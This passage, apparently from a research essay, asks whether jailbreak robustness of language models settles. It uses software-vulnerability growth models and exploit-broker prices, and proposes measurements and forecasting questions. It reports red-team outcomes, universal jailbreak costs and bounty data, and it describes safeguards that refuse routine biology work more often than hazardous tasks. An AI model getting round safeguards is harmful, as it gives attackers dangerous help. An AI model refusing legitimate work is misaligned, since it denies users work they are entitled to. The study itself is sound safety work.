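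The error on robustness was fairly small and stayed within the forecasters' 90% interval, unlike the errors on mathematics and exam questions. One benchmark in one year can't establish that people are generally too optimistic about robustness. But it does show that robustness can stay the same in a year when capabilities improve sharply, so forecasters shouldn't assume that safeguards will improve as fast as the models.

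### How far the image results apply to language models

RobustBench defines a successful attack exactly, as one that causes a wrong label by changing each pixel by at most 8 steps. Nobody has an equally exact definition of harmful help, so developers of language models can't train directly against it, and testers disagree about what counts as a break. If a simple rule about pixels is wrong for up to a tenth of the images, written rules about chemistry or hacking will probably be wrong more often.

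But defenders of closed language models also have advantages that defenders of RobustBench's image classifiers lack. Those classifiers must label every image, and their attackers know all the parameters and can try as often as they like. An AI company can refuse a suspicious request, ban the user who sent it and keep the model's parameters secret. C could therefore rise much further for closed language models than the image results suggest. Open-weight models are more like the image classifiers, since their attackers have the parameters too.

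### Does old software run out of flaws?

If programmers fixed every flaw that anyone found and never added new code, a program would eventually run out of flaws. In the early 2000s, security researchers disagreed about whether this happened quickly enough to matter. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla couldn't rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years. Only one of the four operating systems he studied showed a decline, and he could think of other explanations for it.

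In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) looked for a decline in OpenBSD, where they thought it most likely because the free operating system's developers have long prioritized security. They followed 15 versions over seven and a half years, from 1998 to 2005, and traced each of 140 reported vulnerabilities to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 were already present in the first version studied, and they are the useful ones for this question because new code can't add to them.

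Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The 95% intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, don't overlap, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance. But it was slow, and half of the reported old flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found.

Fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter had no data on how many people searched, for how long or with what skill. The number of known flaws can also rise while software gets safer, and it rose sharply for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. After a serious flaw called Heartbleed became public in 2014, OpenSSL's developers put far more work into the code and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016. A count of reported jailbreaks is just as hard to interpret unless somebody records how much effort went into finding them.

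The other 53 of OpenBSD's 140 flaws came from code added in later versions. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years and added nine years of the web browser Firefox. Both programs had fewer known flaws per line of code as they aged, mostly because the old code improved. Newly written code was not reliably safer than before.

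### Two growth curves that look alike at first

Engineers use reliability-growth models to estimate how many faults people have yet to find in a product. Let m(t) be the expected total found by time t. In the Goel-Okumoto model,

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

The product starts with *a* flaws, and each has the same chance, set by *b*, of being found in any short period. The total number found levels off at *a*, which would be closure.

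In the Musa-Okumoto model,

m(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λθt).

Here λ is the initial rate of discovery, and each flaw found lowers the rate by about the same percentage, set by θ. People find the easy flaws first and the harder ones more and more slowly, but the total number found has no upper limit.

Suppose testers spend the same amount every year searching one unchanging system, and find 30, 24, 18, 15 and 13 new flaws in five successive years. The maximum-likelihood fit is a = 150 and b = 0.22 for the Goel-Okumoto model, and λ = 36.4 and θ = 0.011 for the Musa-Okumoto model.

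| Year | Total found (invented) | Goel-Okumoto | Musa-Okumoto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 31 |
| 2 | 54 | 53 | 54 |
| 3 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| 4 | 87 | 88 | 87 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | – | 133 | 146 |
| 20 | – | 148 | 200 |
| 50 | – | 150 | 277 |

The curves stay within about one flaw of each other for five years, so no test could distinguish them over that period. One curve predicts 33 further flaws for years 6 to 10, and the other predicts 46. Such a count would typically vary by about six in either direction by chance, so even ten years of data might not show which curve is right.

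The curves imply similar costs for an attacker in the first five years but very different costs later. If the testers spend $1 million a year, the next flaw costs roughly $30,000 at the start on either curve, and between $80,000 and $90,000 after five years. On the Goel-Okumoto curve, the cost then doubles about every three years and reaches $2.4 million after 20 years. On the Musa-Okumoto curve, it rises by only about $11,000 a year and reaches $250,000. An AI company with a few years of falling jailbreak reports similarly couldn't yet tell whether jailbreaks would run out or just keep getting slowly more expensive to find.

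Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability models on OpenBSD's old flaws. Only the Musa-Okumoto logarithmic model fitted acceptably; exponential models, the family that includes Goel-Okumoto, did not. The fitted rate fell from one flaw every 20 days to one every 42. They also estimated from the model that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, but that percentage is hard to interpret because the model's curve has no upper limit. The data for this one system better fit a pattern in which flaws get harder to find but don't run out.

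Both curves depend on people searching in much the same way over time, but AI has recently changed how they search. Xint, a company that sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, tested publicly available models on a critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs from web pages. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that early in 2026 the best model ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding the flaw. In July a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint chose code it knew was flawed, so these prices exclude fruitless searches elsewhere. In October, according to International Business Times UK's *'Black October' Alert* (2026), critical flaws found with AI's help in PHP, a language behind many websites, led to emergency patching and temporary outages. A declining rate of discovery can therefore jump again when a better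 search method appears, which for jailbreaks would mean a fall in C.

Repairs also accumulate less reliably in language models than in software. At least 61% of OpenBSD's code was unchanged after seven and a half years, so most repairs stayed in place. When a company trains a new model from scratch, it replaces every parameter and loses the repairs made inside the old model. It keeps its collection of known attacks and the data for training its classifiers, which are probably the parts of its safeguards that improve most like old code. Repairs to a model are also less exact, because retraining changes its behaviour on many requests at once and may open new gaps, whereas a programmer can usually remove one flaw without changing the rest of the program.

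### What brokers pay for phone exploits

Ozment and Schechter suggested that the cost of finding a flaw might be a better measure of security than the number of reports. Companies were already buying flaws in 2006, but they kept their prices secret. In 2015, a broker called Zerodium began publishing what it would pay for exploits, which are working methods of breaking in through a flaw. Brokers buy exploits for "zero-days", flaws the manufacturer doesn't know about, and sell them mainly to governments. The most valuable exploits take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything.

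Fortune (2015) covered Zerodium's first million-dollar offer, which was for the iPhone's iOS 9 system, and Fortune (2016) covered the increase a year later. 9to5Mac (2019) reported the price list on which Android overtook the iPhone. The 2019 figures for Crowdfense, a broker in Dubai, come from Security Affairs. Its 2024 figures come from 9to5Mac and from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an unsigned compilation.

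| Date | Broker | Highest offer, iPhone | Highest offer, Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Zerodium | $1 million | Not reported |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | $200,000 |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million | $3 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5 million to $7 million | $5 million |

Crowdfense's offer for iPhone exploits grew by about 11% to 18% a year between 2019 and 2024. The compilation cites a rise of 44% a year, which Dellago and colleagues measured across brokers' published offers in 2022.

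Better security is one plausible reason for higher exploit prices. Zerodium's founder, Chaouki Bekrar, told reporters in 2016 that sophisticated exploits were about 7.5 times harder to achieve on iOS 10 than on Android, which matches the ratio of his prices for the two. Android exploit prices overtook iPhone prices in 2019. *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), a memo from CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer security team, named improving Android security as a possible cause.

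Exploit prices depend on demand as well as difficulty, and prices alone can't separate the two. In eWeek's *Demand for Zero-Day Flaws Drives Bug Bounties to Exceed $1 Million*, the exploit dealer Adriel Desautels attributed the million-dollar offer to a buyer who badly needed to get into iPhones, and said that prices in general had "really never changed". Dark Reading's *Bug Bounty Awards Climb as Software Security Improves* includes experts who favor each explanation. Schneier, in *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising*, saw the January 2019 rise as a sign that both demand and difficulty were growing.

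Offers sometimes fall, too. In September 2019 Zerodium cut the price it pays for a one-click iPhone exploit from $1.5 million to $1 million. Bekrar told Vice that his company had begun to refuse some iPhone exploits because so many were on sale. Crowdfense's director agreed that there were more of them, but said not all were good enough for intelligence agencies.

Brokers also usually pay only 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*. The compilation's most dramatic example exaggerates this gap. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, advertised $20 million for a phone exploit but paid one seller $1.3 million for eight exploits, or about $162,500 each. The seller had stolen them from his employer, so he could profit at almost any price, and they may not have been the kind for which the broker advertised $20 million.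 Two ordinary sales are more informative. An iPhone exploit sold for $250,000 in 2012, and the FBI paid $900,000 in 2016 to get into one locked iPhone.

Prices probably understate defenders' gains in one respect. ForkLog reports that faster updates from Apple and Google have shortened the useful life of exploits. If a $2 million exploit works for a year, a year of access costs $2 million. If updates disable each exploit after three months, the buyer needs four a year, and access costs $8 million even though the price per exploit hasn't changed.

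None of this has ended the contest. In September 2026 Apple fixed a flaw that attackers had already used against selected iPhone owners, the second such fix of the year (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks*). Governments can still break in, but few ordinary criminals can pay millions for an exploit. Of the three contests, this one is closest to a high plateau, though AI may lower it. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) describes how the security company XBOW used AI to combine three Chrome flaws, in six days, into an exploit that could run code on Windows computers. The article's headline puts the exploit's value at $250,000. Google has since fixed all three flaws.

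AI companies can patch even faster than Apple, because they don't have to wait for anyone to install an update.

A government that wants to read a particular journalist's messages will pay millions to break into that journalist's phone if there is no other way. Prices for phone exploits could climb for a decade because buyers could not easily switch to another target, whereas someone who wants a language model's help can often switch to a model that is easier to break.

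## Which measurements would show where the contest has settled?

Nobody publishes C year by year under fixed conditions. Testers and companies could publish eight other measurements that together would narrow down the outcome. The table gives the readings expected under each outcome for the best-defended models after several years, unless a row says otherwise.

| Measurement | Closure | High plateau | Low plateau | Cycling |
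|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hours to a universal jailbreak | Searches fail however long they run | Levels off at hundreds of hours or more | Levels off at hours or days | Rises and falls |
| Cost to break the strongest and weakest leading models | Both rise beyond any budget | Both level off above most attackers' budgets | Both level off within a small gang's budget | Both rise and fall |
| Dangerous requests broken within 1,000 adaptive attempts each | None | Few | Many | Few after a new defence, then many again |
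| Share of new finds that are new in kind | No finds left to classify | High, among very few finds | Low, because variants of old attacks still work | Jumps when attackers open up a new approach |
| Old attacks that work on a new model | None | Almost none | Many | Few, until an update lets some back in |
| Time to patch, and recurrence | Nothing left to patch | Fast patches, rare recurrence | Variants return soon after each patch | Quiet periods, then bursts |
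| Bounty size against claims paid | Huge prizes go unclaimed | Rare claims, only for large prizes | Regular claims for modest prizes | Long gaps, then many claims |
| Gap between defended and undefended domains | Grows until testers can't measure it | Wide and steady | Narrow and steady | Widens and narrows |

Most readings, taken alone, fit more than one column. An unclaimed prize could mean closure, a high plateau or a prize that is too small. The two models in the second row could also settle differently, with the strongest on a high plateau and the weakest on a low one.

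### Hours, dollars and repeated attempts

The UK AI Security Institute is best placed to publish how many hours experts need to find a jailbreak, because it tests models from several companies. The latest figures are six hours for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and 74 hours without success for Claude Fable 5.1 in September, the second from a contractor. A useful series would include failed searches and keep the number of experts, the dangerous requests and the company's help the same each time. Otherwise, the hours could rise merely because a company had stopped giving testers inside information.

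Testers could also attack the same old system every year, if its maker kept a frozen copy. Suppose last year's model took six hours to break when it was new and takes two hours with this year's tools, while this year's model takes six. C hasn't risen, but the new safeguards take three times as long to break as the old ones with the same tools. Without the frozen copy, testers would see only the two six-hour results and couldn't tell that both attacks and safeguards had improved.

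The obvious publisher for the cost of breaking a model is FAR.AI, which plans to update its leaderboard as new models appear. In July, its random search found universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58 each, but found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI reported a bound of $14,200 per domain for those two models, which covers only static attacks.

The third measurement therefore uses adaptive attacks, with a fixed set of dangerous requests and a fixed number of attempts. Gray Swan or the Institute could run it, but no regular series exists. The nearest figures come from *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), where two families of adaptive attack got a harmful answer in 5.76% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1. These are rates per attempt for single answers, so they are weak evidence about universal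 jailbreaks. But the newest of the three models, Fable 5.1, had the highest rate, so a newer release is not necessarily harder to break.

Automated judges can make this measurement too high or too low. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) audited its own judge and found that only about 48% to 60% of the reported successes were real, depending on the audit and the set of prompts. A measured rate of 10% would then mean a true rate of about 5% to 6%. FAR.AI's graders, by contrast, missed almost a quarter of the successful attacks. Testers therefore need to publish their judge's error rates and either keep the same judge from year to year or rescore the old answers with the new one.

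### Are attackers running out of ideas?

If attackers keep finding jailbreaks but all of them are variations on known ones, defenders can hope to block whole families at once. A steady supply of new kinds would be harder to defend against. Companies that run bounty programmes have the data to measure how often attackers find new kinds, but they don't publish it. The best public hint is in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), which collected 28 jailbreaks from bounty hunters, government testers and academic papers. Nineteen of the jailbreaks belonged to one family.

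Any such count depends on what "new in kind" means. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores novelty by how far an attack is from known examples and public benchmark patterns. This is easy to automate, but an old idea in new words might score as new. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest a more practical test, which counts a failure as new if existing fixes wouldn't stop it. This suits jailbreaks because what matters to the next attacker is whether an attack gets past those fixes.

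It is easier to measure whether old attacks still work, because anyone with a collection of them can rerun it on each new model. *JailMeter* (2026) ran 11 published methods against four Llama and eight GPT models and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within one family. Some of the smaller models also resisted well, but only because they couldn't follow the more complicated attacks, so an attack can fail because the model is too weak to be useful to the attacker.

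Old attacks may also fail on a new model by chance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that the same training can produce models with different weaknesses. An attack tuned to last year's model could lose some of its power on this year's even if the company had not changed its safety training. A fair test would compare the attack's success rate on the new model with its success rate on the old model retrained from scratch. Only the company could do that retraining, and it would be very expensive for a leading model.

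### Patches, prizes and neglected domains

Time to patch should run from the first report until the fix also stops close variants. Recurrence could be the share of patched jailbreaks that a tester gets working again within 90 days, given one day of work on each. The only well-known recent figure is the 19 days Fable 5 spent offline, which reflects a government dispute as much as engineering work.

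Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would collect and grade reports, then publish the number and severity of each model's jailbreaks and how long the fixes took. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988, and in July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. An outside body matters because a company can make its fixes look fast by timing them only from when it accepts a report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon and got only an automated reply, and a report like that would never appear in the company's own statistics.

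Bounties could turn C into something like a market price. Suppose a company offers $20,000 for a universal jailbreak and nobody claims it for six months. The company then doubles the prize, and three people claim it within weeks. Finding a universal jailbreak probably costs a skilled person less than $40,000, though the three might have already found theirs and waited for a better offer.

There is little published data on claims. Sharma and colleagues received 113 reports during the two-month test of Anthropic's prototype classifiers, and none met the standard for a universal jailbreak. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks, and Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing. The companies also decide which claims count, so a strict rule or a hidden scoring guide can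 keep the number of paid claims at zero whatever C is.

Of the eight measurements, the gap between domains is the easiest to misinterpret. Davies reported jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests on the same model. That gap could shrink because safeguards in the neglected domains had improved or because the biological safeguards had become easier to break, so the Institute or FAR.AI would have to publish the time for each domain.

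Refusals can have a large gap even within a single domain. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on biology questions. For the four models that refused dangerous questions most reliably, 42% to 45% of the dangerous questions they answered were on one high-risk theme, which the paper does not disclose. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that theme.

### How many weaknesses did both teams miss?

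Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Red teams can do the same with weaknesses. Suppose team A finds 20 and team B, working separately, finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team A found 10 of B's 15, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of everything there is, the total is

N = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30.

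Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 of an estimated 30, so about five remain. The estimate is rough because the teams found so few, and a standard 95% interval for the total runs from 25 to about 36.

A third team can also test the estimate. Team B found half of the weaknesses that Team A found, so a third team as good as B should find about half of the remaining five. If it finds 12 new ones, the estimate of 30 was too low.

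The calculation rests on four assumptions. The set of weaknesses must stay the same while both teams work, so the company can't patch anything between the two searches. The teams must be independent, every weakness must be about equally easy to find, and the judges must be able to tell when two reports describe the same weakness. If the judges recognised only five of the ten matches, the estimate would double to 60.

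Unequal difficulty distorts the estimate most. Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses, and two teams search for them independently. Each team has an 80% chance of finding each of 20 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of 80 hard ones. On average, each team finds 16 easy ones and 4 hard ones, and 13 weaknesses appear on both lists. The estimate is (20 × 20)/13, or about 31, when the true number is 100. The lists overlap so much because the same weaknesses were easy for both teams.

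Shared methods make this worse, because neither team will find a weakness that their common tools can't reach. In Timm and colleagues' tests of Grok and Gemini, random search and expert choice had similar patterns of success across domains (rank correlation 0.93). The expert found many more jailbreaks, but Timm and colleagues think both methods exploited the same weak points. Both searches used the same 67 building blocks, so a large overlap between them would be no evidence about attacks built from anything else. Teams that divide up the work have the opposite problem, because their lists hardly overlap and the estimate comes out much too high.

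Chance also affects the overlap. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) repeated the same attack search against the same safeguard and compared which requests it broke each time. On one safeguard, the correlations between pairs of runs were 0.66, 0.66 and 0.31, where 1 would mean the same requests. Each red team should therefore search twice, if it has the resources, to show how much overlap to expect between teams. If a team's second search rediscovers only 60% of what its first search found, we can't expect that team to rediscover 90% of what another team found.

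### What is the chance that the next find is new?

A second estimator needs only one list of finds. It estimates the chance that the next item is of a new kind as the share of items so far whose kind has appeared exactly once (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Alan Turing devised it during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a bounty programme receives 40 working jailbreaks. Six kinds account for 32 of them, and the other eight are each the only one of their kind. The estimate is

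8 / 40 = 20%.

This works because we can check whether each of the 40 jailbreaks would have been new to somebody who had seen only the other 39. Eight would have been, because each was the only one of its kind.

The estimate has a direct connection with C. Suppose the 40 successes came from 100,000 attempts at 50 cents each. One attempt in 2,500 worked, so a jailbreak cost $1,250 on average. If the company now blocks all 14 known kinds, only a new kind will do. The chance of finding one is about 8 in 100,000 per attempt, or one in 12,500, and C rises to $6,250. Blocking everything known multiplies C by 40/8 = 5. If only one find in 50 were the sole example of its kind, the same effort would multiply C by 50. A falling share of one-off finds therefore means that patching is gaining power. (In practice attackers would stop trying the blocked kinds and put the time into new ones, so C would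 rise less.)

Software testers already use the method to estimate how likely they are to find another bug. *STADS* (2018) cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/n for n observations. The typical error could therefore be as much as 16 percentage points with 40 finds, which makes the 20% estimate almost useless, but it is at most about three points with 1,000 finds. No company has published close to 1,000 sorted jailbreaks for one version of its safeguards.

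The rule also assumes that the finds are independent draws from a source that doesn't change, but people don't hunt for jailbreaks that way. If one person posts a method and 30 others copy it, the repeats lower the estimate even though nobody has searched anywhere new. Teams that all start from the same public toolkit have the same effect. A bounty that pays only for the first report of each jailbreak raises the estimate, because people don't bother to send in duplicates and nearly every find looks unique.

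Sorting matters as much as counting. If the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* each count as a separate kind, the estimated chance that the next is new is 100%. If the family of 19 counts as one kind, the estimate is at most 9/28, or 32%. (The collection isn't a random sample, so neither figure is a real estimate.)

Companies that check the number every day and stop testing as soon as it looks low enough will tend to stop on a lucky day. Li and colleagues solve this with an upper limit that holds, with a chosen probability, throughout the test, so testers can check as often as they like. They also adapt it to cases where the test tasks differ from real use in a known way, or where an automated judge does part of the grading. But the guarantee covers failures in the use that the company expects, and a determined attacker will look for failures outside it.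 *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) makes this point about software, saying that the estimate applies to an attacker whose resources are similar to the tester's or smaller.

### Robustness at a fixed level of usefulness

A company can improve almost every row of the table by refusing more requests. Suppose version A of a classifier blocks 0.1% of harmless requests and costs $10,000 to break, while version B blocks 1% and costs $50,000. B costs five times as much to break, but it is the worse classifier if A, with a stricter threshold, would also block 1% of harmless requests and cost $80,000 to break.

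To compare classifiers at the same rate of over-refusal, testers have to choose a set of harmless requests. Anthropic's January 2026 system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. Refusal rates can be much higher on harmless questions close to the boundary. BioTIER contains 398 dangerous or restricted biology questions that models should refuse to answer for the general public, and 144 questions that they should answer, many of them deliberately close to the boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the questions it should refuse, the best score of the 52 models, but answered only 76.3% of those it should answer. Most models answered over 98% of the questions they should answer, often because they refused few questions of any kind.

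Still, security can improve without an equal loss of usefulness. Between two runs in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on harmless ones changed by no more than about two points.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simple refusal rate can be very misleading. It tests 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions with a benign, borderline or dangerous target. The models' refusal rates across all these requests ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The paper also reports Youden's J, the share of dangerous requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked only seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at refusing dangerous requests.

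J also has a weakness, because it treats refusing a harmless question as just as bad as answering a dangerous one. In early November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of BioTIER's dangerous questions and answered 56.7% of the harmless ones, for a J of about 0.56. Grok 4.7 refused about 80% and answered nearly all the harmless ones, for a J of almost 0.8. Someone worried about pandemics would be unlikely to consider Grok safer, despite its higher J. A better report would give C together with the share of borderline questions that the same version answered in the same week.

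The problem is larger for agents, because one refusal can end a long job. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a hidden biological hazard, such as a toxin that the agent could recognise only by examining an attached file. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones, so they did worse than chance by Youden's measure.

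The two refusal rates were strongly correlated across the combinations (0.91). Wintermute and colleagues think the safeguards were reacting to alarming words, which are common in real virology and absent from a well-disguised request. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model had processed the task. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself refused another 4%.

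These figures need some care because the routine tasks, though legitimate, are not all harmless, and a company could reasonably want to keep some of them for verified users. The benchmark also comes from people who want to use AI in biology. One of them, Patrick Boyle, describes his daily experience with leading models as "one of frustration" in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*. But if a model refuses 74% of published biology, its C for biological weapons is high partly because it is of little use for biology.

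### Safeguards change after release

A measurement also needs a date, because a model's results can change within weeks. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first run, and only Claude Opus 4.8 had stayed the same. Gemini had improved, while GPT-5.5 had dropped by 15 points on the dangerous questions and Grok 4.20 by 12.

SecureBio now repeats its BioTIER test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless questions on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November, while its refusals of dangerous questions hardly changed. Grok 4.7's refusals of dangerous questions fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month. Both changes came from the filters around the models.

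BioTIER consists of direct questions, with no attempt at a jailbreak, so it can't show what happened to C. Opus 5.5 might have become more useful without becoming less secure. It might also have become easier to break, since a looser filter can still stop every direct question while letting more disguised ones through. A red team would have had to attack both versions to find out, and outsiders had access to the earlier one only until the update. Red teams could at least use frequent, cheap tests like BioTIER to learn when an old result no longer applies.

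### False signs of settling

Reports of new jailbreaks could fall for reasons unrelated to C, the simplest being that fewer people are looking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe capable red-teamers who stay out of bounty programmes because of the confidentiality agreements, and programmes that open for only a month or two. If reports fell from 20 a year to 10 while the hours of searching fell from 4,000 to 1,000, searchers would be reporting twice as many jailbreaks per hour.

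People may also keep finding jailbreaks without publishing them. Criminals don't publish theirs, and company programmes restrict what participants can disclose. Anthropic's bounty rules for weapons-related jailbreaks forbid participants to reveal even fixed ones without the company's consent, and OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all findings. There are good reasons to keep a working method secret, but much less reason to withhold the number of universal jailbreaks a programme received in a year. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether a lack of published jailbreaks means that the model is secure or that the company is keeping the findings confidential.

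As a jailbreak test ages, its attacks can succeed less often even if models have become no harder to jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) chose its attack settings by their success against three older open-weight models, and acknowledges that some of the attacks are several years old and may have worked better on the models of their time. The red-team study of Claude models shows how large the resulting error could be. One family of static attacks succeeded in 0.04% of about 50,000 attempts on Fable 5, while the adaptive attacks succeeded about 70 times as often.

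Restricted access is harder to judge, because it does protect people. Nobody could jailbreak Fable 5 while it was offline, and a model that only vetted customers can use will have fewer attackers. But the safeguards are no stronger, so C will fall again if the company opens the model to everyone. Restrictions can also shut out friendly testers, as when the UK AI Security Institute didn't get Mythos 5.1 before its release. Independent researchers have a similar problem with public models, since looking for harmful answers breaks the companies' usage policies. When few outsiders can test a model, the lack of known jailbreaks shouldn't count as evidence of a high C.

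## How can these measurements be turned into forecasts?

A good forecasting question asks for the probability of an event that anyone can later check. "Will jailbreaks be solved by 2028?" is a poor question because two people could see the same events and disagree about the answer. If a universal jailbreak cost $300,000 to find, one person might answer yes because hardly anyone could afford it, and the other no because it exists.

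The Manifold market *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* covered almost the same question, with a deadline at the end of 2024. On Manifold, people bet play money, and the price of a bet indicates the probability that traders give the event. The market grew out of a June 2024 prediction by Davidad, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, that jailbreaks would be solved by the end of that year. The market's creator, John David Pressman, would resolve it YES if three experts of similar standing to Davidad said publicly that jailbreaks had been solved. "Solved" meant roughly that a company could put a dangerous model online and be reasonably certain that users wouldn't get at its dangerous capabilities.

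Traders soon argued about the rules. Charles Foster, who was betting on NO, asked whether a company could pass by banning everyone who tried a jailbreak. Foster also pointed out that Pressman and Davidad were both on the list of possible judges and had both bet on YES. Pressman offered to sell, and promised to write a full blog post explaining the decision if Pressman's endorsement ever counted towards a YES. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, reported that three models were still unbroken in a Gray Swan contest with about 500 entrants. Another commenter replied that models of this kind also refused harmless requests, such as explaining how to grow roses.

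On 17 December 2024 the price was 4%. A year later, Davies reported that his team at the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested, so Davidad had been too optimistic.

### Repairing the question

The date is the easiest part to fix. "By 2028" could mean before the year starts or before it ends, so the question should say "by 31 December 2028".

A forecast has to define "solved" by something that a named source publishes. FAR.AI's leaderboard counts universal jailbreaks, so we can ask whether its count is zero. Its 75% threshold also sets how reliable a jailbreak has to be. We still have to choose a domain, such as biology.

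Nobody knows what the leading models of 2028 will be called, so the forecasting question needs a rule for picking them, such as the newest flagship that Anthropic and OpenAI each sell to the public. It should also specify the models' settings. Timm and colleagues note that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer, so a test that allows less reasoning could find more jailbreaks even if the safeguards were the same.

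The question should also define the attacker and the budget. It can require at least as many attacks as FAR.AI ran in July 2026, which was 1,000 random ones and 500 composed by an expert. FAR.AI plans to revise its method from time to time, so the question should specify Version 1.0 of its standard.

A company could still get a count of zero by refusing to discuss biology at all, so the question needs a limit on over-refusal.

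Choosing a judge is harder. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives each cyber jailbreak a level from 0 to 4, but the level depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell. It would have scored high in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it. A forecasting question about level 3 jailbreaks could therefore resolve NO because rival models had caught up, even if no one's safeguards had improved.

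The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A shared scale would help, but a forecasting question based on it would still have to specify the tools used for comparison.

A company can also change its definitions while people are betting on them. Manifold's question *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* depended on a risk level defined in Anthropic's safety policy, and resolved YES in May 2025. A question like this should quote the full definition when it opens.

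Finally, the source might stop publishing. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* would resolve NO if the team dissolved first. That rule is clear, but the market price then combines the chance of a breakthrough with the chance of a reorganisation. Cancelling all bets when the source stops publishing is better. A substitute source works only if it measures the same thing. MLCommons's "resilience gap", for example, is the difference between a model's safety with and without attacks, and nobody could convert that into a count of universal jailbreaks.

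Here is the repaired question:

> On 31 December 2028, will FAR.AI's leaderboard list zero universal jailbreaks in biology for the newest public flagships of both Anthropic and OpenAI? For a yes, the models must have been tested at high reasoning with at least 1,000 random and 500 expert attacks under Version 1.0 of the leaderboard's standard. Both must also have answered at least 80% of BioTIER's harmless questions in SecureBio's last run before that date. If FAR.AI or SecureBio has no results for either model, all bets are void.

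It can be resolved unambiguously but covers much less than the original, because Version 1.0 contains only static attacks. Pressman's market was closer to what people care about, but traders had to trust Pressman to resolve it. Several narrow questions, each tied to a different source, can cover more of the subject without relying on one person's judgment.

### Six questions for 2027 and 2028

The same rules apply to all six questions below. A flagship is the most capable general-purpose model that a company sells to the public from its own servers, so versions for vetted customers don't count. The figures on the source's page at the end of the closing date decide the answer. Whoever writes the question saves a copy of the page on the opening and closing dates, because live pages change. Artificial Analysis makes this easier by keeping the launch results of its new safety index on a separate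 page from the live ones. If a source changes its method and stops reporting results under the old one, all bets are void. A judge who has placed no bets settles disputes.

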